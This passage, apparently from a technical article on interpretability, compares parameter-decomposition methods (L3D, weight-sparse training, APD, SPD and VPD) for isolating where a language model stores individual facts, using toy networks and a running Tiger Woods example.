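Averaging is what mixes the two athletes, so an obvious alternative is to keep the examples apart. Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, do this with a method they call L3D. For each input x, they pick another input at random and use the model's output on it, y, as a reference. They then calculate how the difference between the model's output on x and this reference would change if the weights moved slightly:

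g = ∇_W D(f(x, W), y)

where f is the model and D is a measure of difference, such as the KL divergence. This gradient has one entry per weight. L3D learns a matrix V_in that turns the gradient into a short list of scores, one for each of a fixed number of directions in parameter space. It keeps only the largest scores in each batch, usually the top 10%, and a second matrix V_out rebuilds the gradient from them. Training minimises

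‖g − V_out top(V_in g)‖ / ‖g‖

The columns of V_out are the directions, which Chrisman and colleagues call subnetworks. They restrict them to low rank to save memory.

For the matrix that stores Woods and Bryant, this objective is much more promising than the SVD. If D is the squared error, every gradient for Woods or Bryant is some vector times that person's key. With one direction per example, the best reconstruction has the two original keys as its read directions, even though they overlap.

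But L3D wouldn't recover the stored outer product for Woods. When Woods is the input and Bryant supplies the reference, the gradient is proportional to (0.4, −0.4)(1, 0)ᵀ, which shifts the output between basketball and golf. Changing the weights in this direction would alter Woods's answer most quickly. L3D's directions have length one and arbitrary signs, and they need not add up to W. They can show how to change the weights to alter a fact, but not how much of the current weights the fact accounts for.

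Chrisman and colleagues tested L3D on small networks whose mechanisms they knew. One network passed ten inputs through a hidden layer of only five units to produce ten different weighted sums. L3D found one subnetwork per input with a reconstruction error of 6.4%, and the weights it implied matched the true ones closely (r² = 0.92). It also found separate subnetworks in a deeper network that squares each of its five inputs, though the error was 32%. Moving the weights along one subnetwork's direction mainly changed the corresponding output. Larger moves began to affect other outputs, because a gradient describes the network's behaviour only near the trained weights.

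Chrisman and colleagues tried L3D on only one language model, a small one that generates children's stories. They split a single attention block into 100 subnetworks, with a reconstruction error of 40%. Among the ten subnetworks they liked best, one mattered after "Thank", where the next word is usually "you", and another after "Once upon". Others helped to choose the second character in a pair of names or the noun after "the". These subnetworks capture grammar and stock phrases, not facts about particular subjects, and the team didn't decompose any MLP layer of a language model. Using a direction for one fact would also have been inefficient, since only 100 directions had to cover all the text. It is still unknown whether L3D can isolate facts in a real MLP, given many more directions and many sentences about each subject.

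### Models trained with sparse weights

All these methods look for simple pieces in models that were not trained to have them. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, instead trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be exactly zero, then looked for the small set of units that the model needs to choose between two possible completions. In such a model, individual weights might already be the right pieces. Gao writes in *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that this approach guarantees that there are few connections and that none of them are just interference, but that the models are very expensive to train. Yan and colleagues put the cost at 100 to 1,000 times that of an ordinary model with similar abilities.

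In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether a short description can capture when a single weight matters. They set one weight to zero and recorded where in a body of text the model's predictions changed most. They then gave these places to a language model, which wrote up to 100 candidate descriptions as short Python functions, such as one that returns "true" if the current word is "import" or "from".

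They then scored each description f by removing the weight everywhere except where f is true:

recovery = 1 − (L_f − L₀)/(L_∅ − L₀)

Here L₀ is the loss of the intact model, L_∅ is the loss without the weight, and L_f is the loss when the weight is present only where f is true. For a description to be good, restoring the weight only where f is true must recover at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it only where f is false must recover no more than 25%. f must also be true for no more than half of the text. These requirements resemble the second and fourth of the five conditions on a fact-specific component, applied to one weight, because the weight has to matter where the description applies and be dispensable elsewhere.

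Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim compared two sparse models with two ordinary, dense ones. Some descriptions could have passed by luck, so in a stricter test they had to do well on average across ten new samples of text. These are the shares of nonzero weights that passed:

| Model | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
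| Dense, simple stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The abstract gives the share for sparse models as 12 to 31%, which falls between the results of the two tests. The share also varies by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model writes the descriptions. The four models ranked in the same order throughout, so the advantage of sparse training looks solid even if its size is uncertain.

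Most of the successful descriptions were about a single token. One neuron in the Python model responds to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights, with separate weights that seem to handle one-, two- and three-digit numbers. A neuron for verbs of speech has some weights that activate it on those verbs and others that suppress it on verbs of thinking. These parts are much smaller than a neuron, but they still correspond to kinds of token. The descriptions rarely covered more than two or three neighbouring tokens. Python functions of this sort can't express an idea such as "a phrase that refers to a person", but they could test for "Tiger" followed by "Woods".

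In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the main experiments of Gao and colleagues and found evidence that the circuits don't reflect how the sparse models compute their answers. The criticism applies to circuits obtained by pruning a model for one narrow task. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim avoid part of the problem by leaving the rest of the model intact and measuring each weight across varied text, but their test can only identify when a weight matters and not what it contributes.

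Sparse training would produce a part for a single fact if it led to a simple design in which one neuron fires only for Tiger Woods and one coordinate of the residual stream stands only for golf. The weight connecting them would then be the golf fact, and setting it to zero would erase Woods's sport without affecting his birthplace or other golfers. An ordinary model that stores 2 bits per weight needs about five weights for a 10-bit fact. But if only 1% of the weights are nonzero, the position of each nonzero weight can itself carry about 8 bits, so a single weight could come close to holding a whole fact. The design also needs a separate neuron for every person. In a model with more people than neurons, people would have to share neurons, and the fact would again depend on several weights that are also used for other people.

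Neither sparse model is a good place to look for facts about athletes, since one learned from Python code and the other from simple stories. But a model of code also has to memorise facts, such as that programmers abbreviate the "numpy" library to "np". The phrase "import numpy as" is short enough for the kind of description that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim use, though their detailed examples concern digits, the ends of strings and verbs of speech. An easy first test would be to check whether any weight matters for "np" and not for the abbreviations of other libraries.

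## Parameter decomposition by attribution and by random ablation

Parameter decomposition tests during training whether the model can do without most of the pieces on a given input. None of the factorisation methods tests this while choosing its pieces. Parameter decomposition suits stored facts well because only a tiny share of all text requires the model to recall, for example, which sport Tiger Woods plays.

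The first two versions of the method differ mainly in how they determine which parts of the model are needed to process an input. Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) estimates this from gradients, while stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) removes parts of the model by random amounts and measures the effect on the output. Both can recover the known workings of small artificial networks. Nobody seems to have published a test of either method on a network trained to memorise facts, so their relevance to facts has to be judged from the results on small artificial networks and from the objectives the methods optimise.

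### The shared aim

Both methods split the model's weights θ into components P₁, P₂, …, P_C that add up to θ. Each component is simple, and only a few are needed for any one input. Braun and colleagues, who developed APD at Apollo Research, expect the fact that the sky is blue to correspond to "a single vector in parameter space that implements this knowledge", even if it spans several layers.

In episode 41 of the podcast AXRP (2025), which is about APD, Lee Sharkey, who worked on both methods, compares them with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder can be seen as looking for a short description of a layer's activations, which are the results of computations, while APD looks for a short description of the computations themselves.

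Braun and colleagues make "short" precise by counting bits. Naming one of C components takes log₂C bits. Saying how strongly an input uses it takes α bits for each unit of its rank, where the researcher chooses α. The description length for an input x is then

bits(x) = Σ (log₂C + α · rank)

with the sum running over the components that x needs, and with a component's rank added up over all the matrices it touches.

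Suppose there are 1,024 components, so identifying one takes 10 bits, and α is also 10. Two separate rank-one components take 20 bits when an input needs one of them and 40 when it needs both. Merged into one rank-two component, they take 30 bits in either case. Merging therefore uses fewer bits on average if more than half of the inputs that need either component need both. A larger α favours smaller components, and if α is zero, everything merges back into the whole model.

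These requirements leave a loophole. Suppose someone trains a separate expert network for each task that the model can do, calls the experts' weights P₁ to P_{C−1}, and defines the last component as whatever is left over:

P_C = θ − (P₁ + … + P_{C−1})

The components add up to θ, and one expert is enough for any input, but the experts may have nothing to do with how the model works. For example, a lookup table for athletes that someone trained years after the model could qualify as part of it.

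Requiring that unneeded components can be removed partly and in any combination closes the loophole. If we keep one expert and remove half of the leftover component, we get a jumble of unrelated weights, and the output is wrong. But there are infinitely many combinations to check, so both APD and SPD have to use an approximation.

### One training step of APD

Each APD component is a full set of weights, as large as the model. One extra component, which is always on, holds all the biases (constants that a layer adds to its values). Training starts from arbitrary components and adjusts them while the model stays fixed.

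For each batch of inputs, APD first runs the original model and calculates how each output f_o would respond to a small change in each weight. It combines these gradients with the components to give every component an attribution:

A_c(x) = √( average over o of (∇_θ f_o(x) · P_c)² )

The dot product estimates how much output o would change if P_c were removed. Squaring the estimates keeps positive and negative changes from cancelling.

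APD then uses batch top-k selection, which keeps the components with the highest attributions across the whole batch. In the smallest experiment, a batch had 2,048 inputs and k was 0.211 components per input, so APD kept 432 components per batch. One input could get several of them and another none.

For each input, APD adds up the selected components to get a reduced set of weights κ(x), and runs the network a second time with these weights. Training then lowers a weighted sum of three losses:

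- faithfulness: ‖θ − Σ P_c‖²
- minimality: D(f(x, θ), f(x, κ(x)))
- simplicity: Σ |λ|^p, over the singular values λ of every matrix in the selected components

D measures the difference between two outputs, as in L3D. The minimality loss trains the few selected components to reproduce the original model's output for that input on their own.

The simplicity loss is a substitute for rank, which changes in whole-number steps and so provides no useful gradient for training. It is based on a Schatten norm with an exponent p of at most 1, or a quasi-norm when p is below 1. With p = 0.9, a matrix with a single singular value of 1 contributes 1 to the loss, while a matrix with the same Frobenius norm but two singular values of 0.71 contributes about 1.46. Training therefore pushes each component to use as few directions as possible.

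Each matrix has its own singular values, so the loss also favours components that stay in one layer. If the golf fact is spread over five MLP layers, as Pythia's lookup of athletes suggests, it needs at least five ranks, but it would need only one rank if it were stored in a single matrix. Braun and colleagues list this as a flaw because they want to describe the network's algorithm rather than its architecture.

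### What APD found in three toy networks

Checking whether a method like this is right requires a network whose mechanisms, the separate parts of its computation, are already known. Braun and colleagues used three such networks.

The first is a toy model of superposition that Elhage and colleagues designed in 2022. It squeezes five inputs into two hidden dimensions and then tries to restore them:

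x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each input is zero 95% of the time, so the network can usually treat them one at a time. Training arranges the five columns of W as a regular pentagon. If the columns have length one, switching on one input also sends 0.31 to each of its two neighbours and −0.81 to the other two. A negative bias and the ReLU remove this interference.

When only one input is on, only its column of W matters, so the natural components are five matrices, each with one column of W and zeros elsewhere. A singular value decomposition cannot find them, because W has rank two and yields at most two pieces. APD found all five. The columns it learned pointed in almost exactly the right direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998, but were about 11% too short. In a larger version with 40 inputs and ten dimensions, the similarity was 0.996 and the columns were 6.5% too short.

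In the second network, an MLP layer with 50 neurons has to compute 100 functions, yᵢ = xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ), one for each input. Each input is nonzero 1% of the time and enters along its own random direction in a 1,000-dimensional residual stream. Every neuron helps compute several functions. Braun and colleagues gave APD 130 components because some always die during training, and APD learned one component for each of the 100 functions. Each component used much the same neurons for its function as the original network did.

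They then tested whether the components could be removed by deleting a random half of them on each input. If they spared the components for the active inputs, the output barely changed. If they deleted those too, the error grew a lot. Some components, however, also held part of a second function, and deleting one of these did no harm until an input needed that function. Similarly, a component that seems to store only Woods's sport could also store part of the fact about someone else's, and a test on sentences about Woods alone would never reveal it.

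Much of this mixing depends on k. Inputs activate one function on average, but some batches exceed that average. With k = 1, those batches contain more active functions than APD can activate components for, so it puts two complete functions into one component. With k = 1.28, which Braun and colleagues used for their main results, APD can almost always activate enough components, but the extra ones let it spread one function over several. Requiring each component to be rank-one in every layer nearly eliminated both problems, because a rank-one matrix cannot hold two of these functions.

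The third network splits the 50 neurons between two layers, which makes it the closest of the three to the example of the blue sky. APD again found components for single functions, now with weights in both layers, but more components than before held two functions. Braun and colleagues also built a network by hand, in which 40 neurons compute four wave-like functions. APD was especially hard to train on this network. Even in the run they chose as a good example, some weights ended up in the wrong component.

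### Why APD doesn't scale

The sensitivity to k is a serious problem because someone decomposing a language model wouldn't know in advance how many components a sentence needs. The memory and compute that APD requires are another problem. If we wanted a component for each of 28,700 facts, as many as a random 768-dimensional memory can hold, APD would need 68 billion numbers for one W_out matrix in GPT-2 Small, plus the same components' entries for every other matrix in the model. The attributions also take one backward pass for each output, and a language model has tens of thousands of outputs.

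Gradient estimates of a component's importance can also be badly wrong. Suppose a model chooses between "golf" and "tennis", and a single component gives "golf" a lead of 10 in the scores that the model turns into probabilities. The probability of "golf" is then 0.99995. Small changes in the lead barely affect the probability at that point, so the gradient predicts that removing the component would lower it by only 0.0005. The real drop is 0.5, because the two sports tie without the component. The estimate gets worse the more strongly the model has learned a fact, at least if the outputs are probabilities. Braun and colleagues give a similar warning about attention heads that put nearly all their weight on one token.

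### One training step of SPD

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced the full-size components, the top-k selection and the gradient attributions. SPD writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one subcomponents:

W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + U_C V_Cᵀ

Subcomponent c reads from direction V_c and writes to direction U_c. The number of subcomponents, C, can exceed the rank of W. For the GPT-2 matrix, 28,700 subcomponents require 110 million numbers, about 1/600 of what APD would need. A mechanism that spans several ranks or layers has to be assembled afterwards from subcomponents that activate together.

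SPD replaces attribution with causal importance, a number g_c(x) between 0 and 1 that is meant to show how far subcomponent c must stay switched on for input x. If it is 0, the subcomponent can be removed by any amount. If it is 0.95, at most 5% of it can go. Measuring this directly would mean trying every combination of removals, so SPD trains a predictor. Each subcomponent has its own tiny network γ_c, typically with 16 hidden neurons, whose only input is how far the activation vector a points along the read direction:

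g_c(x) = σ_H(γ_c(V_c · a))

The function σ_H cuts off anything below 0 or above 1. (In practice it leaks slightly beyond those limits, so that a value stuck at either end can still recover.)

SPD then draws a random number r_c between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent and turns it into a mask:

m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c) r_c

The mask is therefore equally likely to fall anywhere between the importance and 1. SPD multiplies every subcomponent by its mask, runs the network with the masked subcomponents, and compares the output with the original model's.

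Training uses four losses. The faithfulness loss is the same as in APD. A reconstruction loss measures the difference D in output when all the matrices are masked, and a second, less noisy reconstruction loss does the same with one layer masked at a time. The importance loss, β Σ g_c^p, penalizes every subcomponent that the predictor marks as important. Without it, the predictor could set every importance to 1, and nothing would be removed.

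The subcomponents and the predictors train together. If a mask weakens a subcomponent that the model needs for an input, the reconstruction loss rises. Training then either raises that subcomponent's predicted importance or rearranges the subcomponents so that fewer of them are needed.

### Masks on three subcomponents

Imagine a matrix that stores the sports of Tiger Woods, Kobe Bryant and Serena Williams in one subcomponent each. When the input is Woods's key, the first adds 1 to the score for golf. The others should stay silent, but the keys overlap a little, so they add 0.1 to basketball and −0.1 to tennis. The predictor says that only the golf subcomponent matters, and SPD draws 0.3, 0.8 and 0.1:

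| Subcomponent | Importance g | Random draw r | Mask m | Original score | Masked score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woods, golf | 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bryant, basketball | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Williams, tennis | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.01 |

The squared error is 0.02² + 0.09² = 0.0085. If the predictor had given the golf subcomponent an importance of 0 as well, its mask would have been 0.3, and the error would have been 0.4985.

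Averaged over many draws, a subcomponent that changes the output by e when it is removed completely adds e²(1 − g)²/3 to the error. With p = 1, keeping it costs βg. The sum of the two is lowest at

g = 1 − 3β/(2e²)

or at zero if this is negative. With β = 0.01, the golf subcomponent gets an importance of 0.985 and the other two get exactly 0. Any β from about 0.007 to 0.07 leaves golf at 0.9 or higher and the others at 0. Below that range SPD starts to keep interference, and above it golf fades as well. This tolerance, a factor of ten here, is wide compared with APD's sensitivity to k.

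The formula doesn't include how often a fact comes up. If Woods is mentioned in one input out of a million, his subcomponent is still fully important on that input. This is an advantage over the curvature method, which tends to delete rare facts. In practice, though, a predictor trained on only a few mentions of Woods may never learn to detect them.

The masks also deal with subcomponents that cancel each other out. Masking them unequally would distort the score, so both have to be kept. Splitting a subcomponent into two halves doesn't help, because both halves would still be needed and the importance loss would roughly double.

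Backup subcomponents are harder for SPD to handle. When either of two subcomponents is enough to produce "golf", the solution with the lowest loss gives one an importance of 1 and the other 0. The choice between them is arbitrary, and the model could still produce "golf" without the subcomponent with an importance of 1.

One random draw per training step also covers very little of the space of combinations. Bushnaq and colleagues point out in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that nobody had checked whether an SPD decomposition withstands the most damaging masks, so SPD's successor, VPD, searches for them.

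### What SPD found in the toy networks

Bushnaq and colleagues gave SPD 20 subcomponents to decompose the matrix that represents five inputs in two dimensions as a pentagon. SPD recovered the pentagon almost perfectly. Five subcomponents each came to match one column of the matrix, and the other 15 shrank to almost nothing. The results were similar across different random starting points.

| Network | APD: direction | APD: length | SPD: direction | SPD: length |
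|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 inputs in 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 inputs in 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |
| 5 in 2, with an identity matrix | failed | failed | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| 40 in 10, with an identity matrix | failed | failed | 1.000 | 1.031 |

Direction is the average cosine similarity between the true columns and the learned ones, and length is the average ratio of their lengths, so 1 is ideal for both. APD's columns were too short partly because its simplicity loss favors small singular values. SPD doesn't need that loss because its pieces are rank-one from the start, and its importance loss doesn't penalize large weights.

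The last two networks have an extra matrix in the middle that passes the hidden vector on unchanged. This tests for feature splitting, since a transcoder could replace such a matrix with any number of specialised latents. SPD used exactly two subcomponents for the two-dimensional matrix and ten for the ten-dimensional one.

Bushnaq and colleagues explain this by saying that extra subcomponents would no longer add up to the original weights. That isn't quite enough. If w₁ to w₅ are the corners of the pentagon, then

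I = 0.4 (w₁w₁ᵀ + w₂w₂ᵀ + … + w₅w₅ᵀ)

is an exact split of the identity matrix with one term per input. It fails because the first term supplies only 40% of the output for w₁, so the other terms have to stay on too. The sum rule and the masks together exclude the split, and neither would do so alone.

In the network with 100 functions and 50 neurons, SPD split W_in into 100 subcomponents, one for each function, whose weights closely matched the original network's. SPD was given exactly 100 subcomponents, so it didn't have to find the number itself. In the two-layer version it was given 400 and still used only 100. SPD also decomposed a three-layer network with 51 neurons and 102 functions, which APD could not. But the results for networks with several layers depended on the random starting point, and the weights learned in the two-layer network were systematically a little too large.

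APD had split W_out into roughly 100 components, one per function, but SPD found 50 subcomponents that are nearly all active for every input. Bushnaq and colleagues read these as a single component of rank 50 that carries the neurons' values back to the residual stream. They think APD's split was wrong because k was badly chosen. When they made β too large, SPD also split W_out into about one piece per function, but many pieces still mattered a little for other functions, and the output no longer matched the original well.

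This disagreement shows that the supposedly known answer can be wrong. Braun and colleagues believed that W_out contained one mechanism per function, and APD's result matched this belief, so that result alone would not have revealed the error. The network may also be a weaker test than it seemed. Bushnaq and colleagues cite 2025 work by Bhagat and others, whose title states that compressed computation, the task in this network, is "probably not" computation in superposition. One of SPD's developers has since agreed that the network is a less suitable test than the team had hoped.

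Goodfire, the company that most of this work moved to, describes the earlier methods as "too brittle and computationally expensive to scale beyond toy models". SPD is much less brittle and needs much less compute, but its paper tests it only on toy models. Christensen and Smith later applied it to GPT-2 and to a small transformer that continues repeated sequences.

### From toy networks to stored facts

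The toy models share some of the properties that make facts hard to find. Each item is rare, there are more items than dimensions or neurons, and the items overlap. SPD can separate 100 functions that share 50 neurons, which is good evidence that shared neurons alone don't make it fail.

These networks hold far fewer items per dimension, though. The pentagon has 2.5 and the larger version has four, while a random memory at full capacity holds about 37 facts per dimension when d = 768. The items also appear much more often than facts do. In the one-layer network, each function came up about 614,000 times during SPD's training. Matching that count for a fact that appears once in a million tokens would take more than 600 billion tokens.

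Recognising an item is also trivial in the toy models. In the pentagon network, each input has its own coordinate, so the five components read from exactly perpendicular directions and overlap only in what they write. The toy models have nothing like the different wordings of a single fact. The 100 functions differ only in their input, whereas a memory has to attach an arbitrary answer to each subject. A real model also has no list of true mechanisms to compare the decomposition with.

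The obvious next step would be to test both methods on a network trained to memorise facts. Both papers mention that their methods could help explain memorisation, but neither tests this. Hand-built networks would be even more informative, because we know what they contain. A method that is reliable for facts should find fact-specific components in the Hebbian MLP and none in the hand-coded network from July 2026.

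Even in the Hebbian case, the outcome could depend on how D compares outputs. In the single-matrix memory with 28,700 random facts in 768 dimensions, the output for Woods is the golf vector plus interference with about 37 times its squared length. If D is the squared error on this output, SPD has to preserve the interference too, so the Woods term alone is a very poor match. The Woods term is enough if only the highest-scoring answer counts. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest the KL divergence for language models, which falls between these two. It compares whole predictions, so it penalises a masked model for becoming more confident than the original. They advise accepting about as much error as interference could plausibly cause, which requires an estimate of the interference.

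The result for W_out also affects where to look for a fact, since ROME and the Hebbian MLP both put facts in that matrix. In an online discussion of SPD, one of its developers expected real networks to keep their separate mechanisms in W_in and use W_out mostly as a single block, because reading each result out separately would create a lot of noise. A reader then asked about an MLP layer that recognises many known pairs of tokens and writes a fixed vector for each. The developer's first thought was that SPD should split W_in into one component per pair, each active only for its own pair.

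"Tiger" and "Woods" are such a pair, so this is the closest thing to a prediction about the golf fact. But the predicted component would serve every fact the model stores about Woods. Suppose the layer outputs both golf and California whenever its input contains Woods's key v. If u_golf vᵀ and u_California vᵀ are separate components, each adds log₂C + α bits to the description when it is needed. Their sum, (u_golf + u_California)vᵀ, is also rank-one, so it adds the same number of bits whether his sport, his birthplace or both are needed. Separating the two facts therefore never shortens the description, and it lengthens it whenever both are needed.

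SPD's predictors couldn't distinguish the two subcomponents anyway, because both subcomponents read the direction v and so both predictors always receive the same number. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest giving the predictors information from the rest of the network, which would help if the relation comes before the name. In "Tiger Woods plays the sport of", the relation comes after the name, so the predictor would need information from later tokens. At the end of the prompt, the activations contain both the person and the relation, so later tokens aren't needed. If the model looks anything up in the weights there, SPD could in principle give that single fact its own subcomponent.

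## Adversarial ablation and the decomposition of a whole language model

In May 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues released adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) and used it to decompose every attention and MLP matrix in a small language model. VPD keeps SPD's rank-one subcomponents and causal importances, and adds a search for the most damaging masks, a much more capable predictor of importance, and a penalty that pushes subcomponents to specialise. The new predictor and the penalty remove some obstacles to isolating a fact with SPD, but nobody seems to have tested VPD on factual recall.

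### Searching for damaging masks

Testing with random masks can badly underestimate the harm a particular mask would do. Suppose 400 subcomponents that the model supposedly doesn't need each change the score for "golf" by 0.01, half of them upwards and half downwards. Under random masks, their combined effect is typically about 0.06. Random sampling will almost never produce the mask that switches off only the 200 that raise the score, but that mask would lower the score by 2, cutting the odds of "golf" against any other token by a factor of seven.

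When Bushnaq and colleagues trained decompositions with random masks alone, they could find masks that made the model do worse than random guessing, even though those masks affected only subcomponents that the method had marked as unimportant.

SPD turns each importance g into a mask, m = g + (1 − g)r, with a random r. VPD does this too, but adds a second set of r values that it chooses by gradient ascent. It runs the masked model, calculates how a small change in each r would affect the KL divergence from the original model's predictions, and moves each r in the direction that increases the divergence, keeping it between 0 and 1. VPD makes three such updates on each batch of text, while ordinary training adjusts the subcomponents and their importances to reduce the divergence.

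An unlimited search would be too strict. In the same example, the 400 small contributions could be harmless interference from 400 other stored facts. A mask tuned to Woods's key could remove every contribution that helps "golf" and keep every one that hurts it, and all 400 facts would then count as necessary for recalling his sport. VPD needs to penalise masks that do damage on many inputs at once, since that points to a systematic fault in the decomposition.

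When Bushnaq and colleagues evaluate a decomposition, they make the search use the same r for a subcomponent across all the passages in a batch. Interference differs from one subject to the next, so no single mask can exploit all of it. In training they use a substitute that takes less compute. Each r belongs to one slot in the batch and one position in the passage, and it carries over to the next batch, when a different text fills the slot. Each r gets only three small updates per text, so it has little chance to adapt to any one text. They acknowledge that this is a heuristic, because the r values could get stuck at harmless values during training. The evaluation avoids that problem by starting from fresh values and taking more steps.

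### A predictor that sees the whole sentence

SPD's tiny predictors can't distinguish a golf piece from a California piece if both read the direction for Tiger Woods. VPD replaces these predictors with a single transformer that receives the inputs to all the decomposed matrices at every position and can use later tokens as well as earlier ones. In "Tiger Woods plays the sport of", it could therefore learn that the model needs the golf piece at "Woods" but not the California piece.

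This predictor has eight layers and, going by its published dimensions, about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the language model it describes. A network of that size could memorise many facts itself, and in principle it could help the masked model answer "golf" by leaving on only the pieces that favour golf. The masks limit this, since the model must also answer "golf" when other pieces are partly or fully on.

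### The remainder and the frequency penalty

SPD's subcomponents add up only approximately to the original weights. For each matrix W, VPD defines a remainder

Δ = W − (U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + U_C V_Cᵀ)

so that the subcomponents and the remainder always sum exactly to W. The remainder can have any rank, which would make it a convenient place to hide whatever the subcomponents miss. VPD therefore fixes its importance at zero and masks it like any other unneeded piece. If the golf fact were in the remainder, masking would erase it on prompts about Woods and the divergence would rise. A separate penalty also keeps the remainder's entries small.

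The frequency penalty deals with rank-one matrices that do more than one job, such as a golf component used for 300 golfers. A penalty on the number of active subcomponents does not favor splitting such a component. Bushnaq and colleagues had noticed a similar problem in some of their decompositions, where a subcomponent seemed to do one job when its activation was positive and an unrelated one when it was negative.

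For each subcomponent, let s be the sum of gᵖ over all the tokens in a batch. If every importance is 0 or 1, s is simply the number of tokens that need the subcomponent. VPD charges

s + ½ s log₂(1 + s)

The first term is the importance penalty, which SPD also has. The second grows slightly faster than s, so the penalty is larger for one subcomponent needed on 10 tokens than for 10 subcomponents needed on one token each. If 10 different golfers appear once each in a batch, a shared golf subcomponent adds 27.3 to the penalty, while 10 separate ones add 15 in total. The penalty therefore favours a separate subcomponent for each golfer.

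The same applies to a subcomponent that holds two facts about one person. Suppose a batch contains 10 mentions of Woods for which only his sport matters and 10 for which only his birthplace does. The penalty is 63.9 if one subcomponent holds both facts and 54.6 if each has its own. SPD's penalty would be the same in both cases.

This incentive almost disappears for rare facts. A batch contains 64 passages of 512 tokens, or 32,768 tokens, and s resets to zero with each batch. A name that appears once in a million tokens appears in about one batch in 30. If it appears once in that batch, the subcomponent's penalty is 1.5 whether it holds one fact about the person or 10. The penalty can separate two facts about Woods only when both come up in the same batch, which probably happens mainly in articles about him.

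VPD minimises a weighted sum of five losses:

| Loss | What it measures | What it is for | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | KL divergence under the damaging masks | Makes unneeded pieces removable in almost any combination | 0.5 |
| Stochastic reconstruction | KL divergence under random masks | Keeps typical masks harmless and stops training from stalling early | 0.5 |
| Importance | Sum of gᵖ | Keeps the number of pieces needed per token low | 0.0002 |
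| Frequency | Sum of gᵖ log₂(1 + s) | Splits pieces that do several jobs | 0.0001 |
| Remainder | Mean squared entry of Δ | Makes the pieces account for the weights | 10,000,000 |

The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, which gradually makes the penalties close to a count. Both reconstruction losses mask a random selection of the matrices at each step and leave the rest intact. This covers a wider variety of ablations than masking every matrix each time.

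With these weights, keeping a rarely used subcomponent on for one token adds a penalty of about 0.0003 nats. In the invented example where an ablation cuts "golf" from 0.6 to 0.06, the KL divergence is 1.04, more than 3,000 times as large. On the few tokens where the model uses a fact, giving that fact its own subcomponent would therefore lower the loss by far more than the penalty raises it. If VPD fails to isolate facts, the more likely reasons are that each fact appears too rarely in training for VPD to learn a subcomponent for it, or that a shared subcomponent reproduces the fact with an equally small penalty.

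### Grouping subcomponents into components

SPD left it to the researcher to group subcomponents from different matrices. VPD includes an algorithm for this, which minimises a description length much like the one behind APD:

cost = Σ sᵢ (log₂k + α · rankᵢ)

Here k is the number of groups, and sᵢ is the number of tokens that need at least one member of group i. The algorithm starts with every subcomponent in its own group and merges pairs until only one group is left. At each step it usually merges one of the few pairs that give the lowest objective, with some randomness so that it doesn't get stuck. It then returns to the point where merging stopped reducing the objective.

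For two rank-one groups that equally many tokens need, a merger pays off if

α < ½ log₂k · q/(1 − q)

where q is the share of one group's tokens that also need the other. With 10,000 groups and α = 10, q has to exceed about 60%. Pieces of the golf fact in different MLP layers would pass easily if the model always uses them together at "Woods". But his sport and birthplace would also merge if most mentions of Woods needed both.

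The algorithm counts only pieces that the model needs at the same token. It could group the MLP pieces that look up golf at "Woods", but it can't connect them with whatever reads the answer out at the final "of". Bushnaq and colleagues didn't tune α carefully and rarely used the groups, because they found single subcomponents interpretable enough.

### A language model in 10,000 pieces

For the experiment, the team trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters on about 52 billion tokens from the Pile, a large collection of English text and code. They used VPD to decompose the model's 24 attention and MLP matrices, which hold 28 million of the parameters. They did not decompose the embedding matrix, which holds the remaining 39 million or so and turns tokens into vectors and vectors back into token scores.

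Training started with 38,912 subcomponents and ended with 9,972 in use. On average, 205 of them, or 2.1%, have an importance above zero at any one token. The first layer has 3,709 of the subcomponents in use and the last has 3,472, but the second has only 848, and Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that something went wrong there.

To see how much of the model the pieces capture, the team left out the remainder and measured cross-entropy, the average of −ln p for the token that actually comes next:

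| Pieces kept | Cross-entropy | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The last column shows pretraining compute recovered, the percentage of its training compute that the original model had used when its loss fell to that of the decomposed model. If the original reached that loss after 8% of its training compute, the decomposition recovers 8%.

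The rise in loss from 2.71 to 3.02 means that perplexity is 36% higher, and late in training even a small improvement in loss takes a great deal of compute. The masked versions predict text about as well as the original model did after 4 to 14 billion of its 52 billion training tokens. They have lost most of what the model learned during the rest of its training, or something equally useful for prediction. A fact that appears once in a million tokens would have come up about 4,000 times in the first 4 billion tokens, compared with 52,000 times by the end, so the masked versions may have lost rare facts. The loss can't show whether they have, because it averages over all text.

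Other methods may do no better. Bushnaq and colleagues know of only one comparable figure, 10% for a sparse autoencoder with 16 million latents. That autoencoder replaced a single layer of GPT-4, whereas VPD decomposes every layer of its model at once. But the two models differ hugely in size, and the comparison assumes that their developers used training compute about equally efficiently.

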